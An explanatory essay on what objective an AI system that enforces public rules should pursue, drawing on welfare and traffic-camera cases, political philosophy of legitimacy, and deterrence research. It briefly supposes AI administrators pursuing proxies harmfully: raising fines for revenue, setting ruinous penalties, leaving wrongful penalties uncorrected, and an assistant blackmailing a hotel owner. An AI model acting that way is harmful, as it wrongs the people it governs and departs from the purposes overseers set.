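# What an AI administrator should aim for when it needs people to follow rules

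## What an AI administrator is and why its objective matters

An AI administrator is an AI system that applies rules to people on behalf of a public authority. It may demand something from a person, refuse a request, impose a penalty, or recommend that an official do any of these. Road authorities, welfare agencies and tax offices in several countries now run or are testing such systems. Their spread raises the question of what whoever applies the rules should try to achieve, which governments used to settle mostly by training and supervising staff.

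The term "AI administrator" covers only some of the ways governments use AI. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, list American uses such as Poppy, an assistant for California's state employees, and software that helps North Dakota's Legislative Council summarize bills. Neither applies a rule to a member of the public, so neither is an AI administrator. An AI administrator can be any of the five types of government system that Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*. Programmers write the rules of hand-coded systems. Glass-box and black-box systems learn from data, and differ in how easily people can understand how they work. General-purpose systems include large language models, and agentic systems carry out a series of steps on their own.

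### Systems in public use

In Western Australia, roadside cameras photograph the inside of passing cars from above, and AI software checks every image for speeding, phone use and missing or badly worn seatbelts. According to the WA Government's *Safety cameras*, the software permanently deletes any image without a suspected offence, and at least two people independently review each of the others before the authorities decide whether to issue a fine. The scheme led to fines for 300,000 drivers in its first year, according to Cedar News' *AI traffic cameras fine 300,000 WA drivers in first year* (2026).

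New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development lets software make some welfare decisions without an official. For example, software can renew Jobseeker Support, the unemployment benefit, when an applicant meets all the criteria, according to *Automated decision-making*, a public guide from the ministry's benefits service, Work and Income. The criteria include conduct. RNZ's *Ministry of Social Development to use basic AI to regrant benefits* (2025) described a plan for the system to decide whether applicants had met their obligations. The ministry told RNZ that a staff member would make any decision to decline an application.

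The ministry's legal power now goes beyond that plan. *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law*, a hostile account by the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech, quotes a law in force since 1 July 2026. The law lets the ministry use automated systems to "make any decision, exercise any power" under specified provisions, with appropriate safeguards. The ministry's rules for such systems, in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), already cover decisions about obligations and sanctions as well as entitlements.

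### Advising an official and deciding alone

The Australian cameras flag cases for officials, while the New Zealand system decides alone. Under the New Zealand rules, a decision counts as automated if it lacks "substantial human involvement". That distinction is harder to apply in practice. The Australian software settles every case it does not flag, because the image is deleted without anyone looking at it. The New Zealand software, as the ministry described it in 2025, decides alone only in the applicant's favour and leaves refusals to staff. In both systems, a person is involved in every unfavourable decision.

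How much that person adds varies. Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* (2026) relays leaked figures from a pilot in Athens, where AI cameras produced roughly 13,000 citations in April and May. Police had reviewed 5,500 of them and upheld 400. The rejected citations included 1,300 for phones, seatbelts and similar offences, where the software had mistaken dark objects for phones and reported unbelted passengers in empty seats. The Greek government reports 2,453 confirmed citations over about the same period, which does not reconcile with the leaked figures. But the leaked figures at least suggest that officers were willing to overrule the software.

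An official has less information to decide with when the software also prepares the file. The US tax agency, the IRS, is piloting an AI agent that will "build a case" in suspected fraud, and a person will then decide. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026) asks what records the agency must keep so that a taxpayer can find out what the agent left out. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that staff will make all the decisions, though a review can be stressful for a claimant whatever its result.

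The United Arab Emirates plans to go much further, moving half of its government sectors and services to agentic AI within two years for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*.

### Compliance, and ways of getting it

Compliance means doing what a rule requires, for whatever reason. A driver who buckles up out of habit complies just as much as one who fears a fine. The reasons still matter to an administrator because they determine what it can do to increase compliance.

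An authority deters people from breaking a rule by making them expect a penalty if they do. The WA Government says its cameras are meant to work this way, because the risk of being caught motivates people to drive more safely. It says the aim is to prevent unsafe driving rather than to catch people out, so on this view, ideally nobody would ever have to pay a fine.

Outcome maximization means choosing whatever action scores highest on a measured result, such as revenue, safety or welfare. An administrator that maximized road safety would therefore send warning letters instead of fines if the letters saved more lives. For six months from June 2026, Western Australia sent warning letters instead of fines to drivers whom new cameras on one Perth freeway caught with a phone or a badly worn seatbelt.

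Procedural justice is fair treatment in how an authority makes its decisions, whichever way they go. Researchers usually divide it into four elements:

- voice, the chance to state one's case before the decision;
- neutrality, which means deciding on the facts and applying the same rules to everyone;
- respect for the person's dignity and rights;
- trustworthy motives, meaning that the authority sincerely tries to do right by the people it deals with.

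A camera fine gives the driver little voice, since the driver can object only after it arrives. Work on AI in government often uses the term more narrowly. Rystrøm and colleagues tie it to explanation, meaning that an authority should give reasons the person can understand and contest.

Legitimacy is an authority's actual right to rule, judged by moral and legal standards. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority has that right and that they ought to obey it, and researchers measure it with surveys. An agency may be popular while acting unlawfully, or widely distrusted despite being lawful and careful. The distinction matters for a system that can write fluent, considerate letters, because those letters could raise perceived legitimacy even if the demands in them had no legal basis.

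### Objectives, proxies and Goodhart's law

An objective is the goal that developers or officials train or instruct a system to pursue, and the limits they set on how it does so. In a hand-coded system, the rules define the objective. In a system that learns from data, it depends on the examples and on how heavily the training penalizes each kind of mistake. In a language model, much of it may be written instructions.

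Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, break the task of giving an AI system a goal into three steps. The operator has to work out what it wants and convey this to the system, which then has to turn it into the right actions. Each step can go wrong. Suppose a road authority wants fewer deaths and instructs the system to flag every front-seat occupant without a correctly worn belt. That instruction also covers a passenger who lets the strap slip for a moment. The software must then recognize a belt, and in Athens it had trouble when dark shirts blended into the strap.

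The instruction to flag belts is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the authority wants. Proxies are unavoidable, since nobody can observe a prevented death, but pursuing one hard causes problems. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a parent who wants a child to learn the piano might pay for each minute spent on the piano stool. Minutes on the stool were a fair sign of practice before the payments began, but afterwards the child may well sit there without practising.

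Official statistics on enforcement are open to the same problem. Bunch's *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal* covers the first six months of the Western Australian scheme, in which the cameras led to more than 53,000 seatbelt fines. The state's road safety minister defended their accuracy by saying that the authorities had withdrawn less than four per cent of the fines. But drivers had appealed against only 3,381 fines, about one in sixteen, and about 60 per cent of those appeals succeeded. That 60 per cent doesn't show how many of all the fines were wrong either, because some appeals succeeded through leniency, for instance towards drivers who had collected several fines in a day, and people with good grounds are presumably more likely to appeal. The withdrawal rate tracks accuracy only as long as people with a wrong fine tend to contest it. An agency with a target of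 keeping that rate low could reduce it by making appeals harder.

The damage a poor objective does depends partly on how much freedom the system has. Korinek and Balwit point out that delegation is useful only if the delegate has some freedom of action, and that this freedom causes harm when the delegate's goals differ from those of whoever assigned the task. Software that flags images has little freedom, while an agent that builds a fraud case presumably has more, for instance in choosing which records to consult and when to stop looking.

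### Aligned with whom?

AI researchers call a system aligned when it pursues the goals that people want it to pursue. This definition doesn't specify whose goals an AI administrator should pursue. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, from social alignment, where it takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. They give the example of a recommendation system that raises engagement on a social network, as its operator wished, but also deepens political polarization.

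Recent cases suggest that the gap remains even when the operator is a public agency, which exists to serve the public. An AI administrator could be aligned with at least four things: the agency that runs it, the law, the views of the people it governs, or their welfare.

An agency's use of AI can conflict with the law. In South Africa, the government used automated vetting to decide who qualified for its Social Relief of Distress grant. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) reports that the High Court found the vetting system unconstitutional and invalid. The government has appealed. Athens is a clearer example. Another 3,800 of the rejected citations there were for speeding. The software may have calculated average speeds correctly, but Greek law has no provision for fines based on average speed.

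In Western Australia, the conflict is between the agency and some of the people it governs. 6PR's *‘Robodebt on wheels’* (2026) reports the complaints of the Seatbelt Advocacy Group, whose slogan refers to Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used automated calculations to raise unlawful welfare debts. The group's coordinator, Ross Taylor, objects that the cameras have led to roughly 85,000 fines in a state where 98 per cent of people wear seatbelts, and that they catch passengers doing "very human things" such as handing a dummy to a baby. The two figures are compatible, because a small share of a very large number of journeys is still a large number. His second objection is stronger because it concerns the rule's purpose. The government replies that wearing a belt incorrectly is also an offence, and that a fifth of the people who died in crashes on the state's roads over five years were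 not wearing a seatbelt. What drivers want may therefore differ from what is good for them.

Frazier and Reddie's own proposal has the same difficulty. Representative panels of citizens would work through hypothetical cases, and governments would favor buying the AI models whose reasoning came closest to the panels'. Frazier and Reddie concede that this score rewards similarity rather than quality, so a model could score higher by repeating the public's mistakes. They also expect Goodhart's law to apply once developers train for the score. The public is also split on subjects such as immigration, so there is no single view to match.

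### Three candidate answers and two feared failures

There are three main candidates for what an AI administrator should pursue. The first is deterrence through penalties. Its supporters hold that a rule protects people only if breaking it brings a predictable penalty. The second is the best measured result, which keeps the rule's purpose in view and lets the administrator drop penalties that do no good. The third is fair process together with a rightful claim to be obeyed. Its defenders argue that people are owed a hearing and reasons even when these change nothing, and that an authority with a good claim to obedience needs less force. Fair process and a rightful claim don't always go together, since an official can courteously enforce an unjust rule.

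Real schemes mix these aims. The New Zealand rules require automated decision-making to improve efficiency and effectiveness, and to balance those gains against factors such as the effect on the people concerned. They also entitle anyone who challenges a decision to a human reviewer with the power to correct it. A mixed objective still needs a rule for which aim takes priority when they conflict.

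People who worry about AI administrators fear two opposite failures, coercive rule and neglect. In coercive rule, the administrator gets people to comply through pressure it has no right to apply. The typical harm is wrongful enforcement, a demand or penalty imposed on someone who did not owe or deserve it. In neglect, the typical harm is under-enforcement, in which the administrator fails to apply a rule that people depend on, as tenants depend on safety rules for landlords.

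Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. If the road authority tells its software to flag only the clearest images, fewer drivers receive a wrong fine, but more drivers who were holding a phone go unpunished. Wrong fines are also easier to discover, because the driver gets a letter and has a reason to appeal. If the software deletes an image of a driver holding a phone and that driver hits a cyclist a week later, the cyclist will never learn that the image existed.

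## Deciding what compliance is for and who may demand it

Anyone who writes an objective for an AI administrator must first decide whether the system may demand compliance, and for what purpose. Doing the job well doesn't give it the right to demand compliance, just as a stranger who works out your tax bill correctly still has no right to collect the money. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that legitimacy comes before fairness, because legitimacy determines whether someone should hold power over other people and fairness concerns how they use it. They find that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with accuracy, expertise, efficiency or public acceptance.

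In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) asks what people who govern use their power for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to hold it. Outside rare emergencies, he argues, a good answer to one of these questions can't make up for a bad answer to another. Some of the main accounts of rightful authority focus on whether obeying does people any good, while others focus on whether the people who must obey gave the authority its power.

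### Raz's service conception

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority earns obedience by helping people do what they already have reason to do. In *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, Hershovitz (2003) explains how this conception works.

The test of an authority's legitimacy for a person, called the "normal justification thesis", is whether she will act better on her own reasons by following its directives than by working out what to do herself. A patient who knows nothing about medicine does better by following a doctor, but a patient who is also a doctor may not, unless worry about the illness clouds their judgement. An authority can also pass the test without expertise. Everyone has reason to drive on the same side of the road, so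 a body that can pick a side and enforce the choice helps them all.

Under the "dependence thesis", an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs, so compliance should serve those reasons. On this view, a road authority may demand seatbelts because drivers and passengers have reason to avoid death and injury, but not mainly to raise revenue.

Raz's "pre-emption thesis" holds that a legitimate order replaces some of the considerations you would otherwise weigh, much as a court's judgment stops the parties from arguing the original dispute again. A friend's request for help with the shopping, by contrast, is something you weigh against everything else you might do. An AI administrator's demand is supposed to work like a legitimate order, so a driver who is fined is meant to pay even if she doesn't agree that she deserved it. Raz allows an exception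 for clearly mistaken orders, which may not replace any of the considerations.

### Could an accurate system qualify?

An AI administrator could meet Raz's test for authority in some kinds of work. People have reason to pay the tax they owe and no more, and software can calculate the amount more reliably than most of them can. Raz writes about the authority of persons, but his test doesn't depend on whether the one giving directions is human.

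Raz's test applies to each person separately, however, so a system's average accuracy doesn't settle whether it has authority over a particular claimant. Suppose a system is right about 97 benefit claims in 100. It may be far more reliable than any claimant about the rules, but it isn't more reliable than she is about what she did that week. If its records wrongly show that she missed an interview, she does worse by deferring to it. An accurate system would therefore have authority over many people on many points, but none over some people on others. Even a follower of Raz has a reason to offer people a voice, since hearings help identify the cases where the person knows better.

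Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, discusses two further conditions in Raz's account. The first is that acting on the right reasons must matter more, in the case at hand, than deciding for oneself. A welfare agency's software might predict better than a claimant which career would suit her, but she could still have good reason to choose for herself. The second is that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate. Placani doubts that they often can, partly because they have no common scale for comparing the value of a better decision with the value of making their own. Legitimacy is much harder to judge when an agency is secretive. In the Athens pilot, the public learned how few citations had survived police review only through a leak. Drivers can't sensibly rely on a system whose error rate is secret,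 even if the rate is low.

*Against Deference to Authority* attacks the pre-emption thesis, arguing that a habit of obeying the state, which a person can break when there is good cause, would probably lead to better results than putting one's own reasons aside. If that is right, an accurate administrator has earned only a presumption in favour of obeying it.

Hershovitz's own, deeper objection is that Raz's test judges the content of directives and ignores how the authority arrived at them. That suits medicine, since a patient doesn't care whether the doctor read the literature herself or asked a colleague, so long as the treatment is right. But people object when a government makes decisions in secret, even good ones, because secrecy denies them a part in governing themselves. Raz later modified his account and defended it, including against critics who think that political authority requires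 a special bond between rulers and ruled. Still, Hershovitz's objection seems strongest for the systems that best satisfy Raz's account. An AI administrator that was always right and never answered to anyone would easily pass Raz's main test, but many people would still want to know who put it in charge.

### Democratic authorization

On the democratic account, the people who must obey a rule have to be able to take part in making it. Hershovitz compares this to a football team deciding which tournament to enter, where the members bind themselves and nobody is simply giving orders to anybody else. He thinks participation matters because it gives people some control over their lives and treats them as equals in moral questions, where experts are hard to identify. He doesn't rest the case on consent, since few citizens ever agree to their government's powers, and agreeing to a wicked government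 wouldn't make it legitimate. He admits that it remains unclear how far a vote binds the people who voted the other way.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives a reason specific to AI for letting everyone affected have a say in a system's restrictions. If people knew for certain which values the system should apply, they could justify its restrictions by pointing to the right answer. Because they don't know, the restrictions need a political justification, which giving people a say is meant to provide. The argument has more force when an administrator must make a choice that has no agreed answer, such as how many drivers a road authority should wrongly fine for each life it saves, than when it is doing arithmetic.

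The democratic standard concerns where a system's power came from, so no system can meet it by being accurate, but a legislature can authorize one. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes two strict requirements in German constitutional law. A statute must explicitly permit any interference with freedom or property, and the official who carries it out must be appointed through a chain that leads back to parliament, and through parliament to the voters. New Zealand's law on automated welfare decisions is the kind of statute the first requirement calls for. The second requirement is harder to meet because software holds no office, so presumably the official who answers for the software has to provide the link to parliament.

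Stone and Mittelstadt accept that a body that already holds power legitimately doesn't need new approval each time it buys software. But automation often gives power to someone new. When some American courts adopted COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk before trial, they gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over who stayed in jail. Similarly, a contractor that sets the confidence level at which a camera system flags phone use decides how many innocent drivers come under suspicion. Voters never authorized the contractor to make that decision and may not know that anyone made it.

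Public bodies also have to maintain their democratic authority after the vote. Jebari and Hultin Rosenberg (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy*, argue that public bodies owe people access to the reasons for their decisions, as well as accuracy and efficiency. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), an agency undermines the state's right to govern through law when it lets automation weaken reason-giving, participation and appeal.

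*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that the usual standards of legitimacy apply with less force to algorithms. Secrecy makes human government illegitimate, on this account, because it leads officials to breach duties they owe the public, and algorithms don't seem to be bound by such duties in the relevant sense. This objection is weaker than it looks for an AI administrator, because the agency that runs the system does owe those duties. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that where a person's life or liberty is at stake, even a correct decision by a machine is an injustice, because human dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision. If so, neither accuracy nor a vote could entitle software to order someone's detention, though the argument doesn't cover most fines and benefit decisions.

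### Lazar on algorithmic governance

Lazar sides with the democrats on where authority comes from, but he thinks political philosophers have focused too narrowly on power that works through commands, usually asking what entitles a state to give orders and punish people who disobey. Algorithms can also govern by determining what people are able to do. He imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual society whose designers have removed every forbidden option. Nobody there can steal or assault anyone, so there are no orders, penalties or obedience. The designers still decide what everyone else may do, so it makes sense to ask what gives them the right. Lazar concludes that authority is fundamentally a right to govern, and that the matching duty is not to resist, rather than to obey.

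Public agencies already exclude people in small ways without formally refusing them. If an online benefits form can't be submitted without a document the applicant is unable to get, she can't apply and has no decision to appeal. An objective that limits only an AI administrator's demands and penalties would not cover this kind of exclusion.

An accurate AI would do well on Lazar's question about ends but could fail his questions about how power is used and who holds it. His example is the Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's decisions about users' posts. He thinks its rulings are often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but that it lacks authority to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally. Lazar writes mainly about private platforms. A public agency can more easily show that it is the right body to hold power, since an elected legislature can authorize it. But his requirements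 for how rulers use power still apply to the agency: people must have some influence over the rules, be able to see how officials apply them, get consistent treatment, hold the officials to account, and have a reasonable chance to resist when all else fails.

### Disobedience as information

Lazar explains why a system meant to secure compliance should still leave people a chance to resist. Governments can't watch everyone, so they depend on people choosing to comply. They therefore have to publish the law, and people can criticize it or break it openly and invite others to join them. Lazar calls these "accidental virtues" because they result from the limits of law enforcement. Software that can monitor everyone cheaply, or remove the forbidden option, can secure compliance without them.

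Losing them also leaves the government with less information. When people could break a rule and mostly don't, their compliance is some evidence that they accept it. Lazar similarly says that having the option to resist and not taking it indicates at least a minimal endorsement. If nobody can break the rule, full compliance shows only that the enforcement works.

Breaches can also reveal problems with a rule. Suppose a welfare office requires claimants to report in person every Monday, and in one district half of them don't come. They may be careless, or the bus may not run on Mondays. A system whose objective is attendance would penalize them in either case, and might eventually get people without a bus to walk ten miles. If its objective included the rule's purpose, it would have reason to report the pattern to someone who could change the rule.

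Disobedience is an unreliable sign that a rule is bad, since people also break good rules when it suits them. Breaches suggest a problem with the rule when they are open or cluster among people with the same obstacle, and a problem with the person when they are secret and benefit that person. In Western Australia, seatbelt fines for passengers who hand a dummy to a baby suggest that the rule may be too strict in some situations, but the deaths of unbelted people are strong evidence for requiring seatbelts.

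How much resistance an authority should tolerate is a separate matter. Lazar distinguishes resisting one decision from resisting the ruler, and only the second questions the ruler's authority. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) go further, drawing on early modern Protestant political thought to argue that communities must be able to consent to algorithmic rule or refuse it, and that individuals keep a constitutional right to resist systems that impose orthodoxy or intrude on conscience.

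### Whether authorization changes behaviour

A government might hope that people will also comply more with an authority they have chosen. Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, cite one study in which farmers broke irrigation rules less often if they had made the rules themselves, and another that found less tax evasion in Swiss cantons with more democratic participation. But cooperative communities may both participate more and cheat less, without the participation causing the honesty.

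Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, tested the idea directly in Uganda. In their study, 1,543 farmers from 50 producer cooperatives played a version of the public goods game, according to F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011). In the usual form of the game, each player chooses how much of their money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and shares among everyone. The group earns most if everyone gives everything, but each player earns more by holding back. Baldassarri and Grossman gave one person, the monitor, the power to punish. They picked the monitor at random in some games and let the farmers elect one in others. The farmers responded more to the elected monitor. The comparison alone doesn't show why, since the farmers may have already respected the person they elected.

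Dal Bó and colleagues wanted to rule out the similar explanation that groups which vote for a penalty are more cooperative to begin with. They put people into anonymous groups of four to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new random pairing within the group each round. The players then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a partner who cooperated. A computer decided at random whether to count the votes. If it ignored them, it also decided at random whether to impose the fine. The players learned whether the fine applied and whether the vote or the computer had decided this, and then played ten more rounds. Each player's payoffs, at 50 points to the dollar, were as follows.

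| Own choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| Defect, without the fine | 60 | 40 |
| Defect, with the fine | 48 | 40 |

Without the fine, defecting pays more whatever the partner does. With the fine, cooperating pays slightly more if the partner cooperates and much less if the partner defects. A player who thinks the partner will cooperate with probability *p* does better by cooperating only if 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) exceeds 48*p* + 40(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 15/16, or about 94 per cent. The fine therefore makes cooperation possible, but only among people who trust each other to cooperate.

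Dal Bó and colleagues compared players who had voted the same way and faced the same payoffs. The fine raised cooperation 40 per cent more when the group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. An imposed fine that raised the share of cooperative choices by 10 percentage points would therefore raise it by 14 if the group had chosen it. They also found that what players learned about each other from the result of the vote didn't explain the difference. Resentment might explain part of it, because every imposed fine came just after the computer had thrown out the players' votes.

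*The Democracy Effect* reanalyses these data with a different statistical method and confirms the effect, but finds none in another experiment, where people did real work and their pay didn't depend on anyone else's effort. Perhaps choosing a rule together matters most when people's willingness to comply depends on what others do. That would make authorization more useful for water rationing, say, than for getting claimants to fill in their own forms.

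People may also value having a say mainly for what it gets them. In an experiment Engel describes, participants earned money at a tedious task and owed a 30 per cent tax, which went to organizations on a list. They could pay for more influence over which organizations received it. Those with more influence paid more of the tax they owed. But most of them expected, correctly, that the other participants would also choose organizations they found acceptable. Engel concludes that they wanted influence to get the spending they preferred.

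Voting on rules fails in some groups. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, sorted people into cooperative and uncooperative groups based on how they had played an earlier game. When the experimenters imposed rules with high punishments, both kinds of group generally obeyed and contributed a lot. When the groups voted on the rules, the uncooperative ones didn't reach high cooperation. However, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, found that groups kept cooperating when players could voluntarily transfer their power to punish, because cooperators who didn't want to punish gave their power to players who would. Cooperation failed when players punished as equals without such transfers.

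Together, the experiments suggest that authorization can make a penalty more effective, at least in small groups whose members depend on each other. None of them tested an AI enforcer. They also could not show that an authority has a right to rule, because a majority can vote for an unjust fine and then comply with it willingly.

### Tying the system to law

An AI administrator can look to law for authorization, since in a democracy law comes from a process that people can take part in and change. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, proposes using law to align AI systems in general. He says most writers treat law as a way to penalize badly aligned systems, and he would also have AI systems learn how to behave from statutes and court decisions. Law already has worked-out answers to questions that trouble AI developers, such as whose wishes an agent should follow,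 what an unclear instruction means, and what the agent must not do even if asked. For example, an AI assistant that books a hotel shouldn't blackmail the owner for a cheaper room, even if its user wouldn't mind.

A related proposal is law-following AI, a system that obeys a defined set of human laws even when the person it works for would prefer otherwise or breaking them would help it finish the task. This would matter a great deal for an AI administrator because its employer is also subject to law. In Athens, a system bound by Greek law would not have issued the speeding citations based on average speeds. Under Robodebt, a law-following system would have refused to raise the unlawful debts, however much the agency wanted the money.

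The obvious objection is that laws can be unjust, and many are outdated or badly written. Critics of law-following AI also point to laws, such as loitering rules, that are so broad they work only because police don't apply them to everyone. An AI administrator that applied these laws literally would punish far more people than officials ever have. If police enforce them mainly against homeless people, an administrator that learned from past cases could copy that bias.

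Defenders reply that developers can choose which laws a system must follow, and needn't include every forgotten statute. They add that law can correct itself. The South African court that struck down the grant vetting system relied on a higher law, the constitution, and a system bound to the constitution as well as to the agency's regulations would have had grounds to stop earlier. Most importantly, the alternative is a system that decides for itself which laws are just. People disagree deeply about justice, and Lazar argues that anyone who claims the right to settle such disputes alone fails to treat the others as equals. A developer who trained an AI administrator to overrule legislation would be claiming the right to settle them for a whole country.

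These replies work best where people can change the law. They are much weaker where a law takes the vote away from the people it burdens or forbids them to protest. Engel notes that Germany addresses this problem with an explicit constitutional right to resist illegitimate government. A reasonable position is that the law limits what an AI administrator may demand but does not oblige it to demand everything the law permits. The system should not issue a demand that has no legal basis. If a demand has a legal basis but the result looks unjust, the system can refer the case to an official who has the power to waive the rule and whom the public can hold to account.

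### The values a developer builds in

An administrator built on a language model also follows rules from its developer, which no legislature passed. Lazar examines this through the first "constitution" of Anthropic's model Claude, a list of principles that the company has since replaced. In this method of training, one copy of the model writes pairs of answers, another ranks them against the principles, and the developer trains the model on the rankings. The principles came from sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Some principles overlapped, and they had no order of priority.

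Lazar concludes that the model held some of the power itself, because it did most of the interpreting of the principles. He also concludes that the company had chosen the principles alone, which answers his question about what power is for but not his questions about how it is used and by whom. A clearer document with an order of priority would reduce the model's freedom to interpret, but the company would still have chosen the principles alone.

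Developers' choices lead to different judgements. Engel reports an experiment that gave four leading language models versions of the trolley problem. In the version where pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one, all four models chose to pull it more often than human participants did. In two other versions, including one that involves pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, Claude was very reluctant to sacrifice one person for several, while the other three models were quite willing. These dilemmas are far from benefit claims, but an administrator faces a milder form of the same question whenever a stricter rule would protect many people but penalize a few who did nothing wrong. An agency that chooses a model by price or speed may decide that question without realizing it.

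## What penalties achieve and what they cost

The right to demand compliance does not guarantee it, so authorities usually threaten a penalty. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker published a model of how such threats work, and researchers have been testing its assumptions ever since.

### Becker's model

Becker treats breaking a rule as a choice like any other. A self-interested person compares what she would gain with what she can expect to lose, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance that the authority will catch her. If she neither enjoys risk nor fears it, she complies when

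*p* × *F* > *g*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* is the penalty and *g* is the gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a landlord can save $400 by skipping a safety check, and the penalty for skipping it is $2,000. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, his expected loss is $200, so skipping the check pays. If they catch one in five, his expected loss is $400, and above that rate, complying is cheaper.

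A $4,000 penalty with a 10 per cent chance of detection would have the same effect on him, and so would an $800 penalty with a 50 per cent chance. Inspectors are expensive, whereas raising a penalty costs almost nothing. An administrator that took the model literally and wanted to save money would therefore check very few people and set penalties high enough to ruin those it caught.

Wrongful penalties weaken the threat. Suppose the authority also penalizes 5 per cent of the landlords who did the check. Complying then lowers the risk of a penalty from 20 per cent to 5 per cent instead of to zero. That reduction is worth 15 per cent of $2,000, or $300, which is less than the check costs, so the landlord skips it. An administrator that cared only about deterrence would therefore have some reason to avoid mistakes, but it could also restore the threat by raising the penalty to $2,700 and leaving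 the mistakes uncorrected.

The model also assumes that people know the odds. Most landlords have little idea how often inspectors visit, so the effect of the threat depends on how likely they think an inspection is, and their estimate may be far from the real chance.

### Certainty and severity

Doubling the chance of detection usually deters people more than doubling the penalty, although the two have the same effect in Becker's model. Nagin's review of research on crime, *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of being caught is a more effective deterrent than the severity of the punishment.

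Much of his evidence concerns prison. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who already had two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 per cent lower than that of similar people with only one such conviction, but the sentences probably cost far more than the crimes they prevented. In Richmond, Virginia, longer sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending didn't fall noticeably when people turned 18 and became liable to adult punishment. The threat of prison worked much better in a randomized trial with people who hadn't paid court-ordered fines. The jail term they faced was short, but it would start soon and was very likely if they didn't pay.

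Nagin infers that severity has diminishing returns. A penalty has to be unpleasant enough to matter, but adding years to an already long sentence deters few people or none. Some evidence on fraud fits this pattern. *The effect of prison sentences on financial crime*, a research summary from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, reports that a prison sentence for fraud made the offender's colleagues 27 percentage points less likely to commit financial crimes within three years. That is a very large effect for sentences that averaged only 142 days.

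The certainty of being caught may matter so much partly because people who are arrested can lose their job or the respect of friends and family, whatever sentence follows. A fine that software sends by post presumably causes much less shame. Findings about arrest may therefore overstate what an AI administrator could achieve by detecting more offences.

Speed cameras offer a closer comparison. Dušek and Traxler used the records of more than a million cars over several years. In one method, they compared drivers just above and just below the speed that triggers a ticket or a higher fine. These drivers are otherwise nearly alike, so any later difference is probably due to the ticket or the higher fine. Receiving a ticket reduced the rate of speeding by a third and reoffending by 70 per cent, and the effect was still present two years later. A higher fine had little additional effect.

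In *Fines, nonpayment, and revenues* (2025), Traxler and Dušek estimate that raising a fine by 10 per cent lowers the share of drivers who pay on time by 1.2 percentage points but still increases revenue by about 9 per cent. An AI administrator that aimed to raise revenue would therefore keep increasing fines even though they hardly improved anyone's driving. Explaining what happens to people who don't pay is a cheaper way to get fines paid. In *Salience, Incentives, and Timely Compliance* (2020), Dušek, Pardo and Traxler randomly varied the wording of 80,000 speeding tickets. Stressing the penalties for late payment got more drivers to pay, while stressing only the deadline did not.

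### Tax audits and tax letters

Tax authorities audit so few people that, under Becker's model, far more taxpayers would cheat than actually do. As Antinyan and Asatryan (2024) explain in *Nudging for Tax Compliance*, taxpayers would have to be extremely afraid of risk for the model to match how many of them comply. Most people may comply because they are honest, or because they have no opportunity to cheat.

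Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, ran a randomized experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Half received a thorough, unannounced audit of their 2007 returns, and the other half received none. The next year, some people from each half learned in advance that their new return had either a 50 per cent or a 100 per cent chance of an audit.

The audits in NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* showed that cheating depended heavily on whether anyone else reported the income to the authority. Where someone else did, as employers do with wages, people evaded tax on between 0.2 and 0.9 per cent of the income. Where the authority had only the taxpayer's word, they evaded tax on roughly 37 per cent. Income that only the taxpayer reported was about 5 per cent of all income but accounted for 87 per cent of the evasion that the auditors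 detected.

People who report their own income may be less honest than employees, so these figures alone don't prove that the risk of detection explains the difference. The randomized comparisons are better evidence. People who had been audited declared more self-reported income the following year than people who hadn't, and warnings of future audits also led people to declare more. Since an employer's report makes cheating on wages almost certain to fail, Denmark collects most of its tax without relying much on threats.

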